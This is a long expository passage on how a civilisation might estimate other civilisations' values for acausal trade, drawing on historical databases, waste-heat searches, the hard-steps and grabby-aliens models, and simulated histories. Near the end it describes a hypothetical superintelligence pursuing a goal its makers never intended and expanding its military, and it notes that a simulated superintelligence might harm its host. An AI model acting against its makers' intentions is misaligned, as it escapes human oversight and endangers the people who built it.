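Human societies offer another kind of replay, because large states arose on several continents. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, compared 414 societies, from independent villages to empires, using the Seshat historical database. They divided the world into ten regions and chose three areas in each: one where centralised societies appeared early, one where they appeared late, and one in between. For every century from the start of farming to 1800 or 1900, they recorded which society occupied each area. They collected 51 variables and combined them into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, types of text, and money.

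All nine characteristics were positively correlated with one another, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.88. Turchin and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of characteristics that captures the most variation between societies. That combination, which they interpret as social complexity, captured 77.2 per cent of the variation. It would have captured only about 11 per cent if the characteristics had been unrelated. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* reports that the next combination captured about 6 per cent.

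Turchin and colleagues tested whether the pattern held everywhere by leaving out one region at a time. They used the other regions to work out how each characteristic depends on the other eight, then predicted the characteristics of societies in the missing region. On their scale, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.91 for North America, 0.53 for Europe and 0.08 for Southeast Asia. The lowest medians came from regions with very few societies to test.

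The figure of 77 per cent measures how closely features of a society go together, not how predictable history is. Complex societies appeared much later in the Americas than in Eurasia, and many areas had long periods of little change as well as sudden growth or collapse. Borrowing may explain some of the pattern, since smaller societies sometimes adopted money and writing to deal with larger ones. But people invented writing independently in western Eurasia, East Asia and Mesoamerica, and Turchin and colleagues think the characteristics depend on one another. A large state, for example, may need several levels of officials to pass information along. If large societies of other species have the same need, a trader who knew a society's size could guess something about how it was organised.

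Guessing what other civilisations value would be harder, because none of the nine characteristics records what people cared about. A study of religious belief using the same database shows how hard this information is to recover. In 2019, Whitehouse and colleagues argued in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods, who punish people for wronging others, appeared only after societies reached about a million people. This would matter to a trader because if such beliefs help societies grow, large civilisations elsewhere probably developed something similar, but if they only follow growth, other civilisations might have grown large without them.

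In *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) found that Whitehouse and colleagues' result depended on how they had treated gaps in the record. For 490 of the 801 data points, or 61 per cent, the database had no information on whether people believed in moralising gods. Whitehouse and colleagues had counted all of these as cases where they did not. Only one of the twelve regions had a known absence recorded before the first known presence. When Beheim and colleagues left out the unknown cases or used standard methods to estimate them, the result reversed, and moralising gods came before the growth in complexity.

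The gaps were especially misleading because they were most common in small and early societies without writing. Hawaiians probably believed in spirits that punished wrongdoing well before Europeans arrived, but the database recorded moralising gods there only once Europeans had written about them. Beheim and colleagues estimated that such beliefs typically appeared between 600 and 1,400 years before the first record. Moving the first appearance back by just one century reversed one of the main results.

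According to Retraction Watch, a website that reports on withdrawn research, Whitehouse's group agreed that their findings were less robust than they had claimed. They retracted the paper, but their later *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* reports that correcting the errors and expanding the data did not significantly change the main findings. The order of events is therefore still disputed. Turchin and colleagues also had gaps in their data, but only about 18 per cent of their entries were missing, and they filled these with a range of plausible values instead of assuming a feature was absent. Any civilisation that studies its own past is likely to have a similar problem, because beliefs leave fewer traces than cities do until somebody writes them down.

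### A sample of one

Comparing many human societies doesn't make up for having only one species. They all share human biology, so their values are probably more alike than those of societies from different species. If the correlation between any two societies' values is r, then n societies provide only as much information about other species as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 30 societies are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and studying more could never raise that above 2.

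Earth's history shows that physical laws like ours allow a technological species with values like ours to evolve, so in a large enough universe there are probably others. It doesn't show how common they are, although researchers use the hard-steps model to try to learn something about this from how long evolution took here.

Our own values are also some evidence of what others value. Suppose a civilisation cares about distant suffering and wants to know what share of civilisations do. If it starts by treating every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, it expects the share to be 50 per cent. If it then treats itself as a random draw from all civilisations, the expected share rises to 67 per cent, and the probability that fewer than a tenth of civilisations share this concern falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. This starting point is reasonable for a simple attitude that a civilisation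 either has or lacks, but far too generous for a detailed moral code, which is one of a vast number of possibilities.

But a civilisation that asks this question is not a random draw from all civilisations. Suppose that only 10 per cent of civilisations value open-ended inquiry, but that those that do are nine times as likely as the rest to ask it. Half of the civilisations that ask will value inquiry. If every civilisation that asked valued inquiry, finding that we value it would tell us nothing about how common it is in general, and an initial estimate of 50 per cent should not change. We may also need to correct for the fact that only planets with observers have anyone to ask, though this correction depends on disputed assumptions about observer selection.

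This bias matters less to a trader than to a biologist, because a trader mainly wants to know about civilisations that would cooperate, and those civilisations probably had to ask similar questions first. If inquiry is equally common among the cooperators, the trader needs the 50 per cent figure, even though only 10 per cent of all civilisations value it. Oesterheld's point about early adopters limits this argument, because the people who first think of acausal trade may differ from those who control their civilisation's resources when it starts to cooperate.

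Tool-using animals provide some evidence. Conway Morris cites crows and their relatives as a case of convergence in intelligence, and some crows make tools. Humans could have evolved and asked these questions even if crows were stupid, so crows' intelligence is less subject to the selection effect that applies to our own. But crows are only partly independent of us, because birds and mammals inherited nerve cells and much else from a common ancestor. Crows can therefore show that intelligence evolves fairly readily from that starting point, but not how often life reaches it.

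Studying animals might also help answer Oesterheld's question of which values evolution favours. For example, if care for unrelated companions evolved separately in several social species, it would be less likely to be peculiar to humans. But other animals don't make decisions about what should happen in distant galaxies, so humans are still the only species in which we can study values of that kind.

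## Surveying other technological species

Nobody has yet found another technological species. Finding even a few would give a trader evidence that no study of Earth can provide. A civilisation can start by searching with telescopes from home. Much later, if it or its neighbours spread far enough, it could meet others and study their values directly.

### Searching for waste heat

Using energy produces heat, which a civilisation has to get rid of. In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for this heat. A civilisation that surrounded its star with energy collectors, now called a Dyson sphere, would absorb visible light and give off infrared radiation, which astronomers could detect even if the civilisation had no wish to communicate. In 1964, Nikolai Kardashev classified civilisations by the energy they use. A Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star, and a Type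 III civilisation uses most of the starlight in its galaxy.

The G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) looked for Type III civilisations in data from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the whole sky in the infrared. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) examined about 100,000 galaxies. None of them turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into mid-infrared radiation, and only 50 were bright enough in the infrared to be turning more than half. Most of these probably have natural explanations, because dust around young stars also turns starlight into infrared. Dust also limits how small a civilisation such a search can rule out, whereas in an elliptical galaxy without dust, waste heat equal to a few per cent of the starlight would stand out.

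A search that finds nothing still sets an upper limit on the fraction of galaxies with a civilisation it could detect. If that fraction is f, the chance of finding none in N galaxies is (1 − f)^N. This falls to 5 per cent when f is about 3/N, which *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses as its upper limit. For 100,000 galaxies, the limit is 3 in 100,000.

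*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026) describes a larger search by Lacki, who found nothing among about three million galaxies and concluded that Type III civilisations effectively don't exist in the observable universe. The same rule gives a limit of one galaxy in a million. However, Lacki's result applies only to galaxies that are completely cloaked and very cold. A civilisation using 1 per cent of the Milky Way's starlight, the output of about a billion stars, could escape both searches.

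Michael Hart argued in 1975 that a species that can travel between stars should soon fill its galaxy. Even slow ships could cross a galaxy in about 100 million years, far less than the age of most galaxies. If Hart is right, and if such species go on to capture nearly all the starlight, then Lacki's search implies that very few galaxies had one when the light we now see left them. For the most distant galaxies like ours in the search, that was about two billion years ago. If most spacefaring species stop spreading or use less energy, they could be much more common.

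### False alarms among nearby stars

Project Hephaistos looks for Dyson spheres around individual stars in the Milky Way. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022) set only weak limits on how common partial spheres are, because young, dusty stars give off extra infrared light, as such spheres would. In *Project Hephaistos II*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about five million stars for any with extra infrared light but no signs of youth. They found seven candidates within about 1,000 light years, all M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars.

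Later work has found ordinary explanations for several of the candidates. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos III*, studied all seven and three similar stars. The stars looked like normal M dwarfs, and nothing about them explained the infrared light. The light could instead have come from a dusty galaxy almost directly behind each star, too faint to notice in visible light. WISE's images are too blurred at long wavelengths to separate such a galaxy from the star.

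Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G*, examined one such case. M dwarfs rarely emit steady radio waves that we can detect, so a radio source beside one suggests a background galaxy. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports checks on nine candidates using older images. Two showed clear contamination, five showed weaker signs, and two, including candidate D, showed no obvious signs. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos IV*, then observed candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope and found a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from each star.

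Suazo and colleagues had considered this possibility but underestimated it. They multiplied the chance of a suitable galaxy lying close to a star by the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths, and got between two and three cases. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy was adding to their light. The same calculation for all five million stars gives about 60 cases. Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is too high, because other checks would have removed many of those galaxies. Still, when a survey picks a handful of strange objects from millions, rare coincidences of this kind may easily be more common than civilisations.

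### Civilisations that would not show up

Some advanced civilisations might give off heat that these searches can't detect. *Slysh haloes* (2026) considers structures built for computing. If building material is scarce, their waste heat stays fairly warm and infrared searches are suitable. If the builders most want to make limited energy last over cosmic time, the waste heat would be much colder, and astronomers would have to search at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and radio.

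Some technological species might expand without using much energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that failed searches count against conspicuous Type III civilisations but do not rule out machines that spread quietly. It recommends also looking for weaker signs, such as alien artefacts in our own solar system.

Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that species may have good reason to hide, because selection on a cosmic scale might wipe out those that advertise themselves. Even if it doesn't, intelligent species might keep quiet in case it does. If so, the civilisations we can detect are a biased sample of those that exist. A trader who counted only these would leave out the most cautious civilisations, whose values may differ in other ways too.

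### The hard-steps model

Another explanation for the empty sky is that technological species rarely evolve. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued for this from the timing of our arrival. The Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years, and we appeared after about 5 billion. The average time intelligent observers take to evolve is unknown, but if it were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it were about as long, that would be an odd coincidence, because Carter assumed that evolution and the ageing of stars are unrelated. He concluded that observers usually take far longer to evolve than their star lasts. Most planets then never produce any, and the few that do tend to produce them late.

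Carter attributed this to a few "hard steps", which his *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes as essential to the evolution of intelligent observers but "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose evolution must complete four steps in order, each taking 100 billion years on average, on a planet that stays habitable for 5 billion. The chance of completing them all in time is about (5/100)⁴ ÷ 4!, or one in four million. With n hard steps, the chance of finishing by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ, so a planet that stayed habitable twice as long would have about 16 times the chance in this example.

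On the rare planets where evolution succeeds, n hard steps divide the available time into n + 1 parts that are equal on average, counting the time left after the last step. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses this to estimate n. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left of a habitable period of about 5.4 billion, which implies 3.9 hard steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which implies 12.5. We can't narrow the estimate much further from one planet's history.

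Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. The most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and the average gap between them is about 0.8 billion years. Mills and colleagues accept that this roughly even spacing fits Carter's model, but doubt that an event that happened only once must have been improbable.

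A step may have happened several times but left only one surviving line of descendants, as the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij has proposed for complex cells. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants acquired theirs. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, and if these had died out long ago, we would probably never have known about them. Alternatively, the first success may have prevented any others. Photosynthesis, for example, filled the air with oxygen and so destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

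Mills and colleagues also explain our late arrival differently. Humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. Earth's atmosphere reliably reached such levels only about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of its history so far. Carter found it hard to imagine what could have delayed us, and a lack of oxygen is a good answer. But we would still need to explain why oxygen took so long to rise. If it reached modern levels by a fluke, there could still be hard steps, in geology instead of biology. Mills and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have refuted Carter.

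Astronomers may be able to test the two models by studying the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. Older planets with life should often have plenty of oxygen if Mills and colleagues are right, but only rarely if oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step.

In a large enough universe, even very rare species are numerous, and a trader mainly needs to know the proportion of each type. But the number of hard steps also affects when civilisations appear, and so how much space each can occupy before it meets another.

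### When expanding civilisations would meet

Hanson and colleagues start from the puzzle of why we appeared so early. Some stars will last for trillions of years, and if advanced life requires several hard steps, their planets have a far better chance of producing observers than ours did. By their calculation, more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

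They explain this by supposing that the universe is filling up with "grabby" civilisations, which expand, last a long time, visibly change the regions they control and prevent others like us from arising there. Civilisations like ours must therefore arise before a grabby one reaches their region, so observers who see an empty sky are likely to be early.

The model has three parameters:

- **The power, n**, sets how steeply the chance of a grabby civilisation appearing rises with time. Hanson and colleagues base it on the number of hard steps in Earth's history, with 6 as their middle estimate and a plausible range of 3 to 12.
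- **The timescale** sets how early grabby civilisations appear overall. They fit it by treating today's date as a random draw from the dates when such civilisations begin, whether or not our descendants become one.
- **The speed of expansion** comes from the fact that we see none. At a typical starting date, grabby civilisations should control a third to a half of the universe, and slow ones would cover large areas of our sky.

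Fast-expanding civilisations are hard to see because they arrive soon after their light does. If we ignore the expansion of space, a civilisation that starts a billion light years away and spreads at 80 per cent of the speed of light would reach us 250 million years after we could first have seen it. At 10 per cent of the speed of light, the gap would be nine billion years. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light.

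They simulate a region of space by scattering possible starting points for civilisations at random, drawing a date for each from the power law, and deleting any that an earlier civilisation would already have reached. They estimate that grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants become grabby, they could meet another such civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

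The dates depend on the parameters. With a power of 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the simulated waiting times runs from about 0.5 to 2.2 billion years. With a power of 12 and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, it runs from about 0.2 to 0.9 billion. The doubts that Mills and colleagues raise about hard steps also apply to this model. And if grabby civilisations change their regions too subtly for us to notice, we can't infer how fast they expand from the empty sky.

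The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* describes two possible worlds that differ even more. In the first, which fits the evidence especially well, about 2.5 per cent of civilisations like ours become grabby. About 7,000 grabby civilisations appear in each volume the size of the observable universe, and the median time until one becomes visible from Earth is 1.5 billion years. In the second, which the Center chose because our decisions would matter especially there, about 90 per cent become grabby, but only about 150 appear in the same volume, and the median wait is 20 billion years. The probability of each kind of world depends partly on whether one uses the self-sampling or the self-indication assumption.

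Quiet civilisations would be hard to find in the meantime. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, with a power of 6, we should expect one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are over 10,000 quiet civilisations for each grabby one. To expect one to be active in our galaxy now, the ratio must be over ten million, assuming quiet civilisations last a million years. If they are right, a survey of many species has to wait until expanding civilisations meet.

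### What a survey by contact could record

Contact would let a civilisation directly observe others' values, resources and decision-making, and study how these developed. In *A sketch of acausal trade in practice*, Ngo points out that psychohistory would at first have only our own history to work from, but that encountering aliens could provide much more data for testing its theories. For example, researchers could predict a species' later values from its early records and then check whether the prediction was right.

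A survey could also test Ngo's suggestion that civilisations might end up with one of only a handful of value systems. Suppose there were 20 equally common systems. The chance that ten independently chosen civilisations would have only one or two systems between them is about one in 50 million, so finding this would be strong evidence that 20 was too many. But the civilisations we meet would not be a random sample. If spreading across galaxies requires certain values, expanders could be very alike even if civilisations in general were not.

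Surveyors would also need to be cautious about what other civilisations say about themselves. One that hopes for a better deal has reason to exaggerate its resources or its willingness to cooperate. Records from before contact would be better evidence than statements made during a negotiation.

### Correcting for who gets met

Suppose that 10 per cent of civilisations expand and that surveyors meet only expanders. If 80 per cent of expanders have some trait, such as a strong desire for growth, the survey will put its frequency at 80 per cent. But if only 20 per cent of the rest have it, the true figure is

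0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 20% = 26%.

Meeting more expanders would not correct the estimate. For that, the surveyors have to know what fraction of civilisations expand and how common the trait is among those that don't. If they know that 10 per cent expand but know nothing about the others, the true frequency could be anywhere from 8 to 98 per cent. If 90 per cent expand, as in the Center on Long-Term Risk's second world, the range is only 72 to 82 per cent. If 2.5 per cent expand, as in its first, the range is 2 to 99.5 per cent, and the surveyors learn almost nothing about civilisations in general.

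The surveyors can do better if they meet at least some civilisations that don't expand. In the following example, there are 10,000 civilisations, and the surveyors meet half of the expanders but only one in 90 of the others. They correct for this by giving each civilisation a weight equal to one divided by its chance of being met.

| | Exist | Met | Met, with the trait | Weight | Weighted total | Weighted total with the trait |
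|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanders | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 2 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Others | 9,000 | 100 | 20 | 90 | 9,000 | 1,800 |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 420 | | 10,000 | 2,600 |

Weighting changes the survey's estimate from 420 out of 600, or 70 per cent, to 2,600 out of 10,000, the correct 26 per cent.

Only the ratio between the two weights matters, but the surveyors have to get it about right. Here, an expander is 45 times as likely to be met as another civilisation. If the surveyors thought it was only 10 times as likely, they would estimate 40 per cent. They also need to meet enough non-expanders, because each one has a large weight in the estimate. The standard error is about 4 percentage points with 100 non-expanders and about 11 with 10.

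Expanders might supply some of the missing information. If quiet civilisations outnumber them by a thousand to one, each expander's territory should contain about a thousand quiet civilisations on average, counting those that have died out. An expander that studied their ruins could share what it learned about species that nobody else would ever meet. But ruins may not last for a billion years, and an expander may be able to learn from the surviving ones what a species built but not what it cared about.

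The same problem affects any survey of survivors. Suppose two kinds of species arise equally often and at a steady rate, but one lasts a billion years and the other a million. At any moment, there will be a thousand times as many living species of the first kind. Traits that help a species survive will therefore look more common than they are among all species that arise. Oesterheld argues that the values of civilisations that destroy themselves should count for less anyway, so this bias matters less to a trader than to a historian. A trader who weights civilisations by their resources also has less need to correct for meeting mainly those that expand.

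Early starters would be over-represented too, since Hanson and colleagues find that the earliest grabby civilisations tend to end up with the most territory. One that expands for twice as long at the same speed reaches twice as far in every direction and fills eight times the volume. Suppose that half of all expanders are early ones like this, and that 75 per cent of them have some trait, compared with 25 per cent of late ones. Half of all expanders would then have the trait, but surveyors who picked galaxies at random and recorded who controlled each would find the trait in 69 per cent of cases. This bias is easier to correct than the absence of quiet civilisations, because surveyors can measure each territory and weight each observation by the inverse of the territory's volume.

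Surveys can't correct for places that no signal can reach. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the region that we can still affect has only about 4.5 per cent of the volume of the observable universe. At the densities in its two sample worlds, that region would contain roughly 300 grabby civilisations in one and 7 in the other. Even if these were a random sample, the standard error for a trait that half of them shared would be about 3 percentage points with 300 civilisations and 19 with 7. Neighbours could pass on what they had learned from civilisations farther away, but all of them would live under the same physical laws, so meeting them would not show what kinds of civilisation arise under different laws.

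## Simulating the histories of other civilisations

A civilisation can't visit a universe with different physical laws, but it might be able to calculate what would happen in one. With the laws, the starting conditions and enough computing power, it could simulate that universe and see whether intelligent life appears. The same method would work for planets under our own laws that are too far away to observe. A simulated history isn't an observation of any actual place, but whatever arises often in accurate simulations should also arise often in a large enough universe. A civilisation could therefore use many simulated histories to estimate how common each type of agent is.

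### Tallinn's search for other minds

An early version of this idea comes from a talk by Jaan Tallinn, *Why Now?* (2012). Tallinn, a programmer and investor who helped to launch Skype, imagined superintelligences that want to find and talk to one another. Travel would waste energy, light is slow for a mind that thinks quickly, and no signal can reach the most distant parts of the multiverse. But if a computer could in principle reproduce any physical process, anyone with enough computing power could run the computation that produces a distant superintelligence. If two superintelligences each interact with an accurate copy of the other, the result might be indistinguishable from a real conversation.

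In support of this assumption, Tallinn points out that nobody has yet seen a physical process that a computer couldn't model in principle, and that a model can include quantum randomness. But a single run of such a model shows only one possible outcome, so a trader would need many runs to learn how likely each outcome is.

A superintelligence would also have to decide whom to simulate. Tallinn suggested searching "mind space" by simulating many physically possible superintelligences and picking the most interesting or useful ones to talk to. Many of them would share part of their history, and the shared part needs simulating only once. In what programmers call a tree search, the searcher runs history forward until a superintelligence appears, goes back one step, changes something slightly and runs it forward again. Then it goes back two steps, and so on.

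Suppose a history has ten stages, of which the first seven are shared and each of the last three can go in two ways. That gives eight possible endings. Running all eight histories from the beginning would take 80 stages, but running them as a tree, with each shared stage run only once, takes 7 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 21. Eight of those 21 are versions of the final stage. Tallinn was most interested in this crowding towards the end, which he thought might explain why we find ourselves living when we do.

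Eight endings that branch from one simulated history all involve the same species on the same planet, so they reveal little about other species. If the values in any two endings have a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for related human societies, the eight count as about 1.8 independent civilisations. Branching saves work on each ending, but a survey also needs many separate histories.

### From conversation to trade

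Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*, a half-serious speculation published on April Fools' Day 2018, describes how two players could use simulation to strike a bargain without communicating. The players are in separate rooms, and each has a perfect simulation of the other's brain. One thinks of an offer, checks the simulation to see whether the other would accept and keep to it, and cooperates if so. The other does the same, and both negotiations reach the same result.

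Alexander extends this to whole universes. He supposes that every logically coherent universe exists, and that simpler ones exist "more". A superintelligence could therefore model the simplest universes first and work out which superintelligences they contain. For example, a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips could spare a primitive civilisation in its own universe, and in return one that wants to protect sentient beings would turn an uninhabited star into paperclips.

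Alexander thinks that separate bargains like this would be inefficient. Superintelligences would instead calculate the most likely distribution of others' values, work out how everyone would negotiate, and all adopt an average of those values as a compromise utility function. He concludes that every sane superintelligence would join, because joining always leaves it better off. But a rich member can lose from an average that gives poor members equal weight. Alexander suggests that the rich might accept equal weights anyway, for the same reason that an updateless player pays in counterfactual mugging. He also wonders whether some superintelligence is already simulating different combinations of values to see which would make good bargaining partners.

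He also wrote a short story about a newly built superintelligence that simulates the rival it most fears, one that is older and far stronger. The simulated elder replies that it must have expected to meet something older when it was new, so it had good reason to adopt a rule of mercy towards the weak. They agree to respect each other's values and to leave alone any planet whose inhabitants might one day build another superintelligence. The newcomer can reach this agreement just by recognising that they have both been in the same position, without learning what the elder wants or simulating its history.

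### Why simulate evolved species first

A post on the LessWrong forum, *Our Reality* (2025), gives a reason to simulate the origins of other civilisations. In its scenario, a superintelligence is expanding through space in pursuit of a goal its makers never intended. It wants to know what rivals it will meet so that it can decide how much of its resources to devote to its military. If superintelligences could infer one another's values in advance, they could also avoid some wars and begin trading before they met. One commenter pointed out that a superintelligence that shared its makers' values would want the same information.

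Almost any goal could belong to some superintelligence, so simulating possible superintelligences at random would be a poor way to find out which ones exist. The post argues that evolution can produce a far smaller range of minds. A simulator should therefore start with evolved species and see which superintelligences they build.

Even with a smaller range of starting points, the results could vary widely, because one species might build any of a thousand kinds of superintelligence. *Our Reality* therefore gives more simulation runs to species whose results vary more. A species wise enough to build only machines that share its values would need far fewer runs than a reckless one, because those values limit the machines' possible goals.

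According to the post, the superintelligence would probably also run extra simulations of civilisations that arise early, since they will occupy more space by the time anyone meets them. An acausal trader would have a similar reason to study them, because civilisations with more space have more resources to trade. But a trader would also want to simulate civilisations that it could never meet, which the superintelligence could ignore.

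### Running the survey

A simulator could combine these ideas into a single procedure. It would first choose a star, a planet and a chemical environment, drawing each in proportion to how common it is. Astronomical surveys could supply those proportions for our universe, but for other universes the simulator would have to rely on a measure. It would then simulate the origin of life, the evolution of a technological species and that species' history. Runs that end without producing such a species, presumably the majority, would also be informative.

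The simulator must also decide when to end the simulation. In *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, Tom Davidson says that the period just before a civilisation can lock in deals is exactly what an acausal trader would simulate. A simulation of that period would give information about who will hold power afterwards, what they value and whether they want to trade. *Our Reality* similarly proposes ending the simulation when the species loses control to a superintelligence or ensures that it will never build one, and perhaps earlier if the species has settled which kind it will build.

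Stopping there saves computing power. It also avoids the risks that a simulated superintelligence might find a way to harm its host and that other superintelligences might regard simulating one of their kind as a hostile act. The simulator therefore studies the civilisation that would build the superintelligence and infers how the superintelligence would behave. One commenter objected that a superintelligence would keep changing long after this point, and compared the method to studying human psychology by examining the microbes we evolved from. The objection is weaker if superintelligences protect their original goals from change. Even then, a superintelligence might change its mind about decision theory, so the simulator could know what it values without knowing whether it will trade.

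At the end of each run, the simulator records who controls the civilisation's resources, what they want and the other features that define their type. It then starts again with new conditions, and after the last run it adds up the results.

The simulated people may suspect that they are in a simulation and behave differently as a result. This needn't make the simulated history inaccurate, because people in unsimulated civilisations would have much the same evidence and might well suspect the same thing. Removing the suspicion could therefore make the simulation less accurate.

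### Choosing which histories to repeat

Some points in history matter far more than others. A commenter on *Our Reality* uses poker to explain how a simulator could exploit this. To test a poker-playing program, one could simulate 100 million complete hands. A more efficient test would play out 100,000 opening deals 100 times each, then play the 10,000 deals with the most variable results another 1,000 times each. This takes 20 million hands and concentrates on the deals where more play is informative. In history, the equivalent of a deal with highly variable results might be an assassination attempt that succeeds about half the time and changes who controls a civilisation's first superintelligence.

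A simulator that starts runs on chosen branches must weight the results by each branch's probability before adding them to the total. Suppose it knows that at a certain fork, nine histories in ten lead to an empire that never trades, while the tenth leads to a civilisation with a 50 per cent chance of trading. The true proportion of traders is then 5 per cent. A thousand runs started before the fork would estimate this with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, while the same number started on the uncertain branch, with the result divided by ten, would reduce the error to about 0.16 points. Without the division, the simulator would conclude that about half of all civilisations arising from the fork trade.

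The same problem arises with simulations that others made for different purposes. Davidson suggests that people who simulate civilisations for entertainment would sell what they learn to acausal traders nearby. One reply is that people produce far more information that would be useful to others than they sell. Another is that entertainers might rerun an event ten times and keep the most entertaining result. If a dramatic outcome has a 10 per cent chance each time and they always keep it when it occurs, it will appear in 65 per cent of the histories they sell. A buyer could correct for this only by knowing how the seller chose which results to keep.

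### Psychohistory

In *A sketch of acausal trade in practice*, Ngo imagines psychohistory, a science of how civilisations develop in which theory comes before simulation. The name comes from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, where a mathematician uses psychohistory to forecast the fall of a galactic empire.

Ngo argues that a civilisation that fills many galaxies need not be too complicated for such a theory, because a few principles explain a great deal in many fields where large numbers of agents interact, including evolution and economics. Malthus foresaw that whole economies could suffer "general gluts", or depressions, even though economists still can't reliably predict new kinds of large-scale event. A trader's task is easier than an economic forecaster's in one respect, because the trader needs to know how often something happens, but not when.

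Ngo also expects large civilisations to consist of parts that barely affect one another. If events in one galaxy have little influence on other galaxies, a theory of single galaxies may be enough. In the extreme case, a single process fixes the values of one machine, and copies of that machine spread everywhere. Predicting the whole civilisation's values would then require understanding only that process.

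Researchers could use simulations to test the theory. For example, they might predict what fraction of civilisations become more individualistic as they grow richer, then simulate a thousand histories and count how many do. Agreement would provide little evidence for the theory if they had built the same assumption into both the theory and the simulation. The test is more informative if they program only lower-level rules, such as how individuals learn and compete, and the trend results from those rules.

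Ngo expects psychohistorians to widen their scope gradually:

1. civilisations that began with a species like ours;
2. other kinds of species on planets like Earth;
3. very different planets in universes with similar physics;
4. civilisations under any physical laws.

Each extension takes the theory further from the only history researchers can check. Laboratory populations of bacteria are less likely to converge the more their past environments differ, so success with human-like species wouldn't show that the theory works for other species.

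With enough results, the psychohistorians could identify clusters of similar civilisations. Members of a cluster might have very specific aims, such as running many human-like minds, but Ngo expects trade to concern broader values that others can predict. These include happiness, knowledge, individual rights, fairness and the preservation of a civilisation's heritage. One of Ngo's examples has only two kinds of advanced civilisation. The first cares about happiness, and many of its people live in pleasant virtual worlds that they believe are real. The second cares about truth, and many of its people live austere, unhappy lives in pursuit of it. Each could promote the other's value while giving up little of its own. For instance, the first could help its people understand the world without making them much less happy.

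The traders must also predict how others would divide the gains. Ngo suggests only a few bargaining rules may have good theoretical properties. The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. A trader could work out what each rule recommends and divide its effort according to how many civilisations it expects to prefer each. If the full calculation were too difficult, the trader could look for simple deals between clusters of civilisations. For example, highly individualistic civilisations might become somewhat more collectivist while the nearest collectivist cluster became somewhat more individualistic.

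Simulating histories works best if a few simple principles lead most civilisations towards a small number of outcomes, because others are then likely to discover the same principles and reach a similar estimate of which civilisations exist. Ngo infers that many civilisations will try to be easy to predict, since predictable ones gain most from trade. They can't advertise their predictability to partners who will never see them, so they would have to actually be predictable, perhaps by choosing a standard bargaining rule over an unusual one that suits them slightly better.

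Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, commented that psychohistory is quite similar to what Kosoy calls metacosmology. The names suggest that psychohistory starts with one civilisation and extends to stranger ones, while metacosmology would start with possible universes and ask what agents they contain, as Alexander's superintelligences do. If both methods worked, they should eventually agree on which agents exist. Disagreement would show that at least one was wrong, which would be useful because researchers can't visit most of these civilisations to check.

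### Partners with a common origin

Agents would find it easiest to simulate each other if they began in the same place. Suppose several factions on Earth can't agree on what to do with the rest of the universe. To avoid a war or an unsatisfactory compromise, they divide it up, and each faction sends out probes carrying machines that will pursue that faction's values. The probes travel so far apart that the expansion of space eventually prevents any signal from passing between them.

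On arrival, each group of machines turns much of the local matter and energy into computers, at first only to work out how best to achieve its own goals. It wants to know what the other groups are doing, so it simulates them. It may also know something about their surroundings, because light that left their galaxies long ago can still reach it, even though nothing it sends can now reach them.

The machines may then discover that they have settled in regions that don't suit their goals. A faction that wants to preserve untouched living planets might have a region with few of them, while a faction that wants energy has a region with many such planets but few bright stars. Both would be better off if they could swap regions. They can achieve much the same result if each pursues the other's goals in its own region. Each will do this only if its simulations show that the other is likely enough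 to reciprocate.

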